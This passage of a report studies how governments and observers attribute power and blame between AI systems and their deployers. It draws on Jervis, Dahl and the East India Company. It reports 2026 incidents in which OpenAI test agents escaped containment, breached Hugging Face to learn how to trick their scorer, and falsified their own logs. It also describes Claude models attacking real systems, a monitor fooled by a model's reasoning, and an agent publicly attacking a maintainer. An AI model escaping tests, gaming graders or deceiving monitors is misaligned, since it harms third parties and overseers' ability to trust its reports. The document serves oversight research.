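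In the late 1880s, for example, Germany and the United States were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents there behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that the other's agents were following orders, and became more suspicious of the other as a result. A foreign government could make the same mistake about the trading company's metal purchases. Even if the AI bought the metal without orders from anyone, that government's analysts might still see a corporate strategy, or a plan by the company's home state to deprive their country's arms industry of metal.

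Jervis also noticed that governments get much of their information about another state from its foreign ministry, and tend to mistake the ministry's view for the whole government's. Foreigners who relied on German diplomats to explain Nazi policy often misunderstood it because the diplomats did not know Hitler's plans. A company's executives and spokespeople could likewise describe its strategy honestly and be mistaken about where it comes from.

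Jervis thinks misperception is hardest to correct when people have no concept for what they are looking at. It is easier to correct when they have the concept but think nothing currently fits it. British and French leaders in the 1930s, for example, knew that rulers with unlimited ambitions could exist but did not think Hitler was one. Most analysts have by now heard the idea that an AI might gain power of its own, so they are probably in the second position. They could change their minds, but only if they saw something that the more familiar explanation could not account for.

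Jervis offered these as hypotheses and supported them with historical examples, which are weaker evidence than a systematic test. He was also writing about governments, and many companies are more centralised than a government. In the invented example above, an observer who always credited the managers would be right about 950 companies out of 1,000, but would be just as confident about the 50 they got wrong.

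The records that analysts use encourage the same habit. A company's accounts list what it owns and owes. National accounts divide an economy into sectors such as households, corporations and government. The parties to treaties are states and international organisations. An intelligence report can discuss an AI system, but its author will probably file the report under a country or an organisation. Dahl's theory has the same limit, since it defines the actors in a power relation as individuals, groups, governments and "other human aggregates". His formula works just as well for an AI, but a researcher would have to think of including one.

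Some of the newest records, designed specifically for AI agents, also lead back to a deployer. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) describes a scheme that ties an agent to the organisation that sent it. The scheme comes from GLEIF, the foundation behind the identification codes that companies use in financial transactions. Estonia plans to give agents official digital identities. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) explains that the plan extends the country's existing system for delegating authority and does not aim to make agents legal persons, although some newspapers reported it as legal rights for bots. Both designs are sensible for payments and liability, where a person or an organisation has to answer for what an agent does. But an analyst who looked up the metal purchases in such a register would find the trading company's name and might stop there.

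### Conflicts and reversals

When two parties usually want the same thing, the most direct way to tell which one holds the power is to find a case where they want different things. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses a relevant distinction by the political theorist Brian Barry. For Barry, luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and power is the ability to overcome resistance. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful. An AI whose aims match those of a rising company is lucky in this sense. It might also be powerful, but nobody can tell until the company resists it.

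Jervis describes an episode with the same structure. In 1940, British and Norwegian observers detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and they took the ships' course as confirmation. That course was equally consistent with an invasion of Norway, which followed. While the two routes coincided, watching the ships more closely would not have revealed their destination.

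Suppose the trading company's managers decide, for ethical reasons, to leave a profitable market where the AI has been expanding. If the company is still in that market a year later and the managers cannot explain why, that is much better evidence about who holds the power than another year of profits. This test would catch an AI that gets its way when its aims and the managers' diverge. It would miss an AI that gives way, or one whose aims have not yet diverged from theirs. It could also produce false alarms, since the managers might have stayed because the AI gave them a good argument.

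Lukes and Haglund reject the idea that groups whose interests are satisfied year after year are merely lucky, partly because powerful actors can influence what other people want. If the managers learn everything they know about their markets from the AI, the lack of conflict could be a result of the AI's influence. In that case, waiting for a disagreement would be the wrong way to find out who holds the power.

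The company could instead run an experiment in which it withholds the AI's recommendation on a random sample of decisions and lets the managers choose from independently gathered information. Comparing these choices with the rest would estimate Dahl's original measure, the difference that the AI's advice makes. A large difference would not be sinister in itself, since companies pay for advice hoping it will change their decisions. Investigators would still have to ask whose aims the changed decisions served. The experiment would also not cover decisions that the AI makes without consulting anyone.

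Reversal tests check more directly whether an AI has influence of its own. The managers would pick a policy, order its reversal and see whether it happened, how long it took and what losses it caused. The policy has to be important, because a company that can change its AI's writing style within minutes may still be unable to cancel its metal contracts. People or systems independent of the AI should also confirm the result. Otherwise, the managers would be relying on the AI to report whether it had obeyed.

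If a deployer tried to reverse a policy and failed, that would show it had lost control, but not who had gained it. The obstacle could be a supplier's contract, a shortage of staff who understand the code, or competitors who would take the company's customers. A successful reversal is better evidence, but only about that policy and the period of the test. For example, OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning does not show whether the company could have managed without its latest models for a year. Tests that long are expensive, and a company is least likely to run one when it depends most on its AI.

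### Identifiers, logs and outside access

Identifiers for AI agents would help with the narrower task of working out which system did something. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session with Claude 3, just as each Boeing 747 has its own registration. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that a unique identifier could link an action to the agent, its user, its developers and its deployer. Investigators could then connect purchases an agent made in several places. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that identifiers would allow action against the particular agent causing harm, much as an operating system can restrict one program without stopping the others.

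Unique identifiers could also make an AI's influence harder to see. If three unrelated firms all started buying the same metal, and each firm's agent had its own ID, the register would show three agents working for three companies. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) discusses another attribute, the model hash, a kind of fingerprint of a model's weights. It counts as only a partial identifier because all agents from the same release share it. This is a drawback when looking for one culprit, but the hash might be the most useful entry in the register for an investigator who suspects that a single misaligned model is working through several companies. A match would not prove a common plan, since copies of one model could interpret the market the same way.

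Governments and standards bodies are still building these systems. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that the intelligence official Doug Cossa had said the US government had no unified way to establish an agent's identity across its agencies. The US standards agency NIST began a series of articles on the subject that month with Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), and followed it in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Cao's *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (2026) reports that China has adopted a national standard that gives agents "digital ID cards", partly to encourage businesses to use them. Heather Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) describes several sessions on agent identity at a recent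 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. After the meeting, Flanagan was asking why we want to identify agents at all.

Identifiers are not enough to establish who holds power. They can show which agent placed an order and on whose behalf, but not whether a manager chose the purchase or could have stopped it. Dahl already had the equivalent for the Senate, since he knew which senator had cast each vote.

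Logs come closer to the observations Dahl wanted. A company's software can record when the AI made a recommendation, which options it left out, what the manager opened before approving the recommendation and how long the manager took. A manager who approved a 200-page proposal 40 seconds after it arrived probably did not evaluate it. A company that works through AI could therefore be easier to study than the Senate of the 1950s, if it keeps these records where neither its managers nor its AI can alter them.

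The records would still omit what the manager thought beforehand. A quick approval might come from someone who had wanted the same thing for months. Companies could fill some of this gap by asking managers to write down a preliminary view on important decisions before they see the AI's. They would also need to keep the original records as well as any summaries, particularly if the AI writes the summaries. Investigators cannot use a company's logs to study influence that built up over two years if the company deletes them after 30 days. Other parties can keep records too. A metal exchange, for instance, could store every order an agent sends it, and investigators could compare the company's records with the exchange's.

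The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that investigators need to determine both which system caused a harm and under whose authority it was acting. It adds that the proposed methods, identifiers and auditable logs, were at an early stage and that it was too soon to judge whether they would work at scale. Even if they do, they would trace only the authority that the deployer delegated to the agent. An AI can always stay within that authority and still have more control over the outcome than the people who delegated it.

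Outside investigators with enough access could combine these methods by choosing which policy the company has to reverse, comparing its logs with those of its trading partners, and asking managers to explain past decisions without the AI's help. Managers who couldn't would have been approving proposals they didn't understand, a problem no identifier would reveal. But an inspection covers a limited period, and a system might behave differently during it. Investigators faced with millions of log entries might also need an AI to read them, preferably one unrelated to the system under investigation.

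The greatest limitation is that investigators need permission to get in. A company might refuse to protect its trade secrets, and its home government might refuse on grounds of national security. Both reasons apply whether people or the AI system are in control, so a foreign government could learn very little from a refusal. It could still require identifiers from agents that trade on its exchanges and log what they do there. This way it could trace the metal purchases to a particular model and company, but it would need the company's cooperation to learn whether anyone there could have stopped the purchases.

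## Whom people blamed when AI systems acted on their own

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. At first, neither company knew who was responsible. The break-in gave the agents no lasting power, but it is an unusually well-documented case of people having to decide who was behind something AI had done.

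### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the source

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the models off the internet. Agents running on them reached the internet anyway, and from July 11 to 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, which nobody at OpenAI had told them to do.

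On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but it also referred several times to "the attacker". Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used. It suggested either a commercial model whose restrictions somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model, which people can download and run without restrictions. Both suggestions assume that an outsider had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. The company had also informed law enforcement.

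Journalists made the same assumption. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* refers to "the attacker's agents". Underhill (2026) wrote on July 20, in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, that attackers had used an AI agent to breach the company. The AI was the main reason the story was news, but both reports treated it as a tool that people had used.

OpenAI was no better informed, as its later technical report makes clear.

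| Date | What happened | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The agents compromise Hugging Face | It had an intruder, whom it detected and contained | Its tests were running |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | AI agents did it, but not whose | No connection to itself |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected | OpenAI is a worried customer | It might be a victim |
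| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity | Nothing new | Its agents had misbehaved on its own systems |
| July 20 | The two companies compare stolen credentials | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | The same |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The source | The source |

The July 19 alert came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, connecting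 the two investigations might have taken much longer.

Accounts differ slightly on when OpenAI and Hugging Face were first in contact. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's customer enquiry to July 16, based on a talk by OpenAI staff. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which relays reporting by Reuters, says the companies did not communicate about the hack until around July 20. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but would not specify them. In all of these accounts, OpenAI learned it was the source of the attack after Hugging Face had gone public.

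OpenAI had seen several warning signs before then. On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test, in which agents were using a file-sharing service as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, they found that agents had gained administrator access to the same service. OpenAI took it offline and fixed some of the flaws, and tests resumed on July 7. Incident-response leaders did not yet understand why the message board mattered. So some of a deployer's employees can know that its AI is misbehaving while the organisation as a whole fails to act.

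The agents may have had contact with Hugging Face before the July attack. The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) reported in September that the agents had compromised two Hugging Face user accounts and sent malformed files to the company's servers. OpenAI's report also describes agents using exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, though OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion.

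### Why Hugging Face presumed an attacker

Hugging Face had good reason to suspect a person, because people had directed the best-known earlier cyberattack run largely by AI. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage, and estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* puts the number of targets at about 30. Anthropic blamed the group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers had chosen the targets, told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing, and made a few of the most important decisions in each attack.

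Blaming the group was correct even though Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, because that figure measures labour, not control. If the hackers had changed their minds about a target, the attack on it would presumably have stopped, so Claude had little or no influence of its own. An observer who judged power by who did the work would have credited the AI with power that belonged to its users, which is the opposite of the mistake this report is mainly about.

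AI can also mislead investigators about how many people are behind an attack. The same account of the Mexican breach describes one operator who used two AI platforms against nine government targets in about seven weeks, work that would previously have taken a team. A victim might correctly conclude that a human was responsible but look for a large organisation instead of one person.

Most of the evidence in Hugging Face's logs fitted an attack directed by people as well as it did an AI agent that had escaped a test. The logs recorded more than 17,000 actions at machine speed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces part of Hugging Face's later timeline, in which the company wrote that the agent "followed a standard escalation shape" after gaining a foothold. A spy agency's AI agents could have acted at the same speed and followed the same pattern.

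The agents' targets were better evidence. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, which seemed to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test. Most thieves would have little use for the answers to an AI benchmark. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of intrusions run entirely by AI have a human attacker behind them and 5% are escaped tests. If an escaped test is 50 times as likely as a human attacker's AI to go after benchmark answers, then learning that an intruder went after them raises the probability of an escaped test from 5% to about 72%. But the agents also took passwords and source code, which would interest almost any intruder.

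Hugging Face may have been closer to the truth than its disclosure suggests. Cameron reports in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said the company had suspected a frontier AI lab because the attack was so sophisticated. But Cameron points out that this was only a suspicion. Hugging Face could not confirm it from its own records, and had to make decisions about the police and its customers before it knew whether the intruder was a criminal, a state or a laboratory.

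### What the agents wanted

Even after the companies knew whose agents they were, their explanation of the attack was incomplete. OpenAI and Hugging Face both said the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), two independent AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers without solving the problems properly. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into not detecting this.

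METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also put considerable effort into tampering with the logs of their own actions to deceive the scorer, though investigators could still reconstruct much of what happened. The tampering is a practical reason to keep logs where an AI cannot alter them, because the agents had a motive to falsify their records even without any wish to gain power over OpenAI.

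The review makes it harder to treat "the AI" as a single party. Hundreds of agents, running on two models, joined at different times, and one agent often assigned concealment to others. Anyone who wanted to blame the AI would have to choose between the agent that found a way in, the agent that coordinated others, and the research model that most of the agents ran on.

### Whom people blamed once they knew

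OpenAI accepted that its models had done it. In its July 21 statement (OpenAI, 2026), the company described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test and going to extreme lengths to solve it. It also said it needed better containment and monitoring.

Delangue said OpenAI had no bad intent. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, quotes him calling it "mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he still asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence and for the details of the hack. He seems to have seen the AI as the cause of the hack and OpenAI as accountable for it, a distinction that Carro and Lagnado's participants also made.

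Others concentrated on either the company or the AI system. Cameron reports that the security experts Dan Guido and Jake Williams criticised OpenAI for failing to contain and control its AI. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, argued that AI systems had become a threat themselves and were no longer just tools for human attackers. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI, and thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

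Guido and Miotti could both be right, since the agents chose to attack Hugging Face and OpenAI's weak containment gave them the opportunity. Who was in control is a separate question. OpenAI had the power to stop the agents throughout, but couldn't use it because it didn't know about the attack. The agents could continue their attack only until Hugging Face detected and stopped it.

Some reporting continued to describe the AI as a tool. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says model test was behind Hugging Face hack* says the attack "was carried out using OpenAI's ChatGPT". This wording suggests that somebody used ChatGPT to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI's staff had started a test, and the agents chose the target. English has many familiar phrases for a person using software, and a reporter in a hurry will probably use one.

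### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, and it found a fourth in August. In each case Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

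| Claude model | What it did | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target | July |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials it obtained from one of them | July |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real | July |
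| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | August |

The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The fourth happened in January. Anthropic says that its first search missed the relevant transcripts and that staff came across them while preparing material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other incidents of similar severity.

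The affected organisations had apparently not noticed the activity, so they had not blamed the wrong party for it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company notified the first three on July 27, and that neither of the two it managed to reach had detected the activity. The software registry's security systems had removed the malicious package after about an hour, without anyone needing to find out who had made it.

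Hugging Face's detection of the intrusion led OpenAI to disclose its part in the attack, which led Anthropic to look for incidents of its own. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, Anthropic's incidents might also have remained unknown for longer. An estimate of how often AI systems act against their deployers' wishes, based on the public record in June 2026, would have been too low.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it considered them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It said Claude had attacked real systems because Claude believed they were part of the exercise. This explanation placed most of the responsibility on Anthropic and the partner that had built the tests. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

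Its researchers had tested those beliefs by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with some of the evidence changed. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the transcript were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let it continue, and that it was reckless about the consequences.

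An outsider would need to run this kind of experiment to separate an AI's share of the responsibility from its deployer's. Anthropic could run it because it had the full transcript and the model, while the two organisations it reached in July had neither. Even the full transcript could easily mislead a reader. When Anthropic tried a new monitoring system on the incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated.

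Anthropic found no sign that Claude was pursuing goals beyond the assigned task, coordinating with other agents or trying to evade oversight, so the incidents do not mean that it was seeking power. They show, however, that a deployer can be wrong for months about what its AI has done, and then publish an explanation it has to correct.

### Human acts credited to AI

Observers can also mistake a person's actions for those of an independent AI. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, invited AI agents to post and humans to watch. Many people shared posts in which agents seemed to discuss their own consciousness or propose private languages, and some took these posts as early signs that AI systems were organising themselves. The security firm Wiz then found that Moltbook had no way to check whether a poster was an AI or a person using a script. About 17,000 people owned its 1.5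 million registered agents, an average of nearly 90 each.

Some of the posts probably came from agents that nobody was directing at the time, but a person could also write a post and publish it as an agent, or tell an agent what to write. Readers could not tell from the text which had happened. Dahl's researchers had a similar problem, since they could see how a senator voted but not whose lead the senator had followed. Moltbook's attraction was that humans were not supposed to be speaking there, which made the error more likely.

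In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. The agent's account then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name and accusing him of prejudice against AI. Many readers thought the AI had retaliated on its own, while others suspected that a person had written the post or told the agent to write it.

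The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and admitted setting it up and giving it a combative personality, but denied asking for the post or reading it before the agent published it. Shambaugh thought it more likely than not that the agent had acted on its own. If so, it was correct to attribute the post to the agent, though the operator had shaped how it behaved. But the operator had an obvious reason to minimise their own part, and outsiders could not check the story without the agent's full records.

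The two cases differ from the Hugging Face intrusion in what observers hoped or expected to see. Hugging Face's security staff deal with human attackers, so they presumed this attacker was human. Moltbook's audience came to see independent AI agents and often believed they were seeing them. This suggests that people tend to credit whichever party they already had in mind, rather than always crediting the human or the organisation. For a foreign government studying a successful company, that party would usually be the company or its home state.

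### How people divide blame in experiments

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because researchers can tell participants exactly who did what. In Carro and Lagnado's story of an AI that hacks bank accounts on a user's orders, participants blamed the user much more than the AI. The story resembles the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people gave the orders. The finding is less informative about the Hugging Face intrusion, which nobody ordered.

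Research on self-driving cars is closer to the case of managers who fail to check their AI. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control of the car, and one could override the other. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, but when both made errors, they blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that the public might therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars.

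The trading company would often be in the second situation. If its AI bought up a metal against the company's interests and a manager approved the purchase without understanding it, both the AI and the manager would have made a mistake. The car experiments suggest that people would mostly blame the manager. That may be fair, since checking was the manager's job. But replacing the manager would not change the AI's aims, and the next manager might be no better at judging its proposals.

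In contrast, Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) found across three studies of moral wrongs involving AI that people blamed an AI more when they saw it as having a more human-like mind. There was also some evidence that they blamed the company involved less. Joo warned that organisations could use AI as a scapegoat. A company that wanted to avoid responsibility for the metal purchases might therefore benefit from giving its trading system a name and a personality, and describing it as having made its own decision.

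These findings are compatible, because people seem to focus their blame on the human when they think of the AI as equipment that somebody should have supervised, and on the AI when they think of it as more like a person. If so, how a deployer describes its system could affect whom people blame without changing who controls it.

It is unclear how far this applies to governments. The participants read short stories and had no stake in the outcome, whereas intelligence analysts can spend months on a case and may have strong reasons to prefer one explanation. More importantly, the participants were given facts that analysts lack. Awad and colleagues told people whether the human or the machine had made the error, while Hugging Face had to work out whether there was a human at all. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how people divide blame among parties they know about, but little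 about whether people would think to look for an AI's influence.

### Fear of AI and distrust of those who run it

Opinion polls raise a similar problem, because a person worried about AI might fear the systems, the companies that build them, or both. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked about AI and companies separately. It surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October.

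One question was whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Another was how confident they were that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

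The experts were far less worried about AI than the public was, but they distrusted AI companies almost as much. So, at least among people who know the subject well, strong distrust of the companies can exist without equally strong worry about AI. A government could misread what people wanted if it took public concern about AI as a demand to restrain AI companies, or took a demand to restrain the companies as concern about AI.

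Neither question measures which party people think has the power or is likely to gain it. Someone could be concerned about AI in daily life because of job losses or fake videos, without imagining that an AI might steer a company. Someone else could distrust companies because they expect companies to lose control of their AI systems. Researchers could learn more by describing a powerful company that relies on AI and asking respondents who they think is really making its decisions. The survey also took place almost two years before the Hugging Face intrusion, so it cannot show whether the incidents of 2026 changed anyone's mind.

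### From single acts to lasting power

Every incident in this section was a single act or a short series of acts. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted three days, and each of Anthropic's test runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. This substantial record of misbehaviour does not by itself establish that the agents had influence a deployer could not readily reverse.

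OpenAI could reverse most of what its agents had done to its own systems once it understood the situation. In the first hours of July 20, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disabled 311 file repositories the models had used to communicate. Three days later, the company reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but it found and stopped one more version on July 29.

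Part of what happened at OpenAI came closer to an accumulation of power. On July 19, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The access had passed from one group of agents to another without any human deciding that it should. But the later agents were still trying to complete a test, and there is no evidence that the earlier ones left the material as part of a plan to keep power.

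It was also easier to identify who was responsible in these cases than it might be if an AI gained influence through its deployer's ordinary business. Hugging Face knew that somebody had wronged it, so it hired forensic specialists and contacted the police. OpenAI had its own reasons to investigate because its agents had attacked its systems. A company whose AI tripled its revenue would have no comparable reason to find out who was responsible, and its customers and shareholders would probably be glad to credit its managers.

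## Historical cases of power gained in another's name

The incidents of 2026 ended too quickly to show how observers respond when someone gains power in another's name over years. Two conquests are closer examples. The English East India Company governed Bengal as an official of the Mughal emperor, and Spaniards overthrew the Mexica, often called the Aztecs, alongside allies, many of whom regarded the war as their own. Everyone knew the newcomers existed, but rivals misjudged how much they could do, and sometimes whose war it was.

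### The emperor's revenue collector

London merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. The Company was still a group of foreign traders with a fortified settlement at Calcutta when Siraj-ud-daula, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the town in 1756. The next year it helped to overthrow him and installed a nawab of its choosing, whom it replaced with Mir Qasim in 1760. Mir Qasim then fought the Company, largely over its employees' private trade. In October 1764, at Buxar, the Company's army defeated the combined forces of Mir Qasim, the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the emperor Shah Alam.

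The following August, Shah Alam granted the diwani, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, to the Company, which had just beaten him. *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative* points out that he controlled none of these provinces at the time. Bengal and Bihar had been independent since the 1740s, and the Marathas occupied Orissa, so he was granting a power he could not exercise. According to Banglapedia, the Mughals had kept the diwan, the official who held this right, separate from the governor so that each would check the other, but the nawabs had reduced the diwan to one of their own officers.

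The documents in Ramsay Muir's *The Making of British India* (1915) set out how the money was divided. The emperor would receive 2.6 million rupees a year, about £260,000. The nawab would receive up to about 5.4 million, a third of it for his household and the rest for his troops and police. The Company would keep whatever remained, in return for maintaining an army to protect the provinces. The nawab still had formal authority over law and order, but the Company, which paid his allowance, held the real authority.

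In 1765 Robert Clive, the East India Company's governor in Bengal, explained how to keep the nawab dependent on the Company. An earlier governor had advised the nawab Mir Qasim to save money and to train and pay a proper army, and within two years Mir Qasim felt strong enough to defy the Company. Clive wanted the next nawab to believe that the Company's troops were "his best, his only support against foreign enemies", and he wanted the nawab's officers to look to the Company for protection against the nawab.

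Clive considered getting rid of the nawab but kept the title, partly because French, Dutch and Danish traders would submit more readily to a native prince, according to Thomas Babington Macaulay's essay on him in *Critical and Historical Essays*. The French had fought the Company in India for years and could see whose army had won, but the nawab's name let them comply without openly deferring to a competitor. A foreign government might likewise suspect that an AI was running a trading company and still negotiate with the managers, because it had no accepted way of dealing with anyone else.

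It was less obvious where all this would lead. The historian P. J. Marshall, in *The new regime* (2008), describes 1765 as the dividing line between Mughal and British Bengal only "in retrospect". Clive wrote that he wanted little more territory, because a policy of conquest would end with the whole empire in arms against the Company. Muir takes such statements at face value and concludes that the British never planned their Indian empire. That seems generous, given Clive's plan to keep the nawab weak. But a rival who had read Clive's letters in 1765 would have found that he was determined to control Bengal but had no plan to rule India.

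The Company outgrew the authority it had borrowed from the British state as well as the emperor's grant. Swati Srivastava read the records of 16,740 meetings of its managers and shareholders for *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022). She found that as the Company grew through wars, it came to claim sovereign authority as its own right, where it had once claimed only a privilege delegated by the British state.

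### The alliance of 1780

Indian rulers saw the danger at the time. By late 1779, British commanders were hearing of a general alliance against them. It included the southern states of Mysore and Hyderabad and the Marathas, a confederation of chiefs headed by the Peshwa's government at Poona. *The Second Anglo-Maratha War* (2024), a summary of work by the military historian Anil Athale, describes the plan. The Marathas would keep one British army busy in the west while Mysore attacked Madras with Hyderabad's help, and the Maratha ruler of Nagpur would attack Bengal. The allies agreed not to make peace separately.

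They were right that they faced a common threat, but each also had his own quarrel. James Grant Duff, a British officer who wrote an early history of the Marathas, describes most of these quarrels in the chapter *From 1779 to 1782*.

| Ruler | His quarrel with the British | How his part in the war ended |
|---|---|---|
| Nana Fadnavis, minister at Poona | They sheltered Raghunath Rao, who claimed the Peshwa's office, and held the island of Salsette | He accepted a general peace, after some delay |
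| Mahadji Sindhia, Maratha chief | He supported Poona, where he also wanted more power for himself | He made peace after British troops invaded his lands |
| Mudhoji Bhonsle of Nagpur | Very little; he joined to keep up appearances | His army took seven months to reach the coast near Bengal, and the British paid it to leave |
| Haidar Ali of Mysore | They had captured Mahé, the port through which he got his supplies | He died in 1782, and his son Tipu fought on until 1784 |
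| Nizam Ali of Hyderabad | They had made a treaty with his brother, whom he distrusted, over the district of Guntur | The British cancelled the treaty, and he stayed out of the fighting |

Warren Hastings, the Company's governor-general, dealt with these rulers one at a time. In October 1780 he offered Poona peace and the return of most of the Company's recent conquests if the Marathas would join the Company against Mysore. Nana Fadnavis refused any terms that left out Haidar. Hastings then sent troops into Sindhia's territory so that the man who had done most to promote the war would suffer most from it. Sindhia opened talks in August 1781, then brokered the general peace at Salbai and received the port of Broach.

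Grant Duff's sequence of offers and defections is more reliable than his opinions of the people involved and their motives. He wrote that "Indian chicane is no match for European honesty" in a chapter that also describes Hastings buying off an army. The sequence is still enough to show that the alliance did not fail because its members had mistaken the Company for something else.

The British had earlier fought as supporters of Raghunath Rao, but by 1780 they were fighting for themselves. Grant Duff thinks Sindhia had not fully understood this. Sindhia expected to find Raghunath Rao with the British army and may have planned to seize him, which would have made sense if the war had still been about Raghunath Rao's claim. The British had left him in Surat.

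Other rulers sided with the Company throughout. Awadh, which had lost at Buxar, signed a treaty of mutual defence with it in 1765 and agreed to pay for any Company troops it used. In January 1780 Fateh Singh Gaekwar, himself a Maratha chief, joined the British against Poona in exchange for territory. He had tried to avoid committing himself until a British army marched into the region and took a fort from the Peshwa. A ruler in his position dealt with the Company as it was then, a neighbour with an army and something to offer.

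Within about ten years of the alliance, Hyderabad and the Marathas were fighting on the Company's side against Mysore. Nana Fadnavis knew who the British were and was reluctant to call in their troops. He did so because he feared Tipu, who was nearer, had built a disciplined army and seemed to be drawing closer to France. World History Encyclopedia's *Anglo-Maratha Wars* describes a contest among four powers with "endlessly shifting alliances of convenience". The Company defeated and killed Tipu in 1799, bound Hyderabad to itself by treaty and deposed the last Peshwa in 1818.

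### A Mexican war with Spanish help

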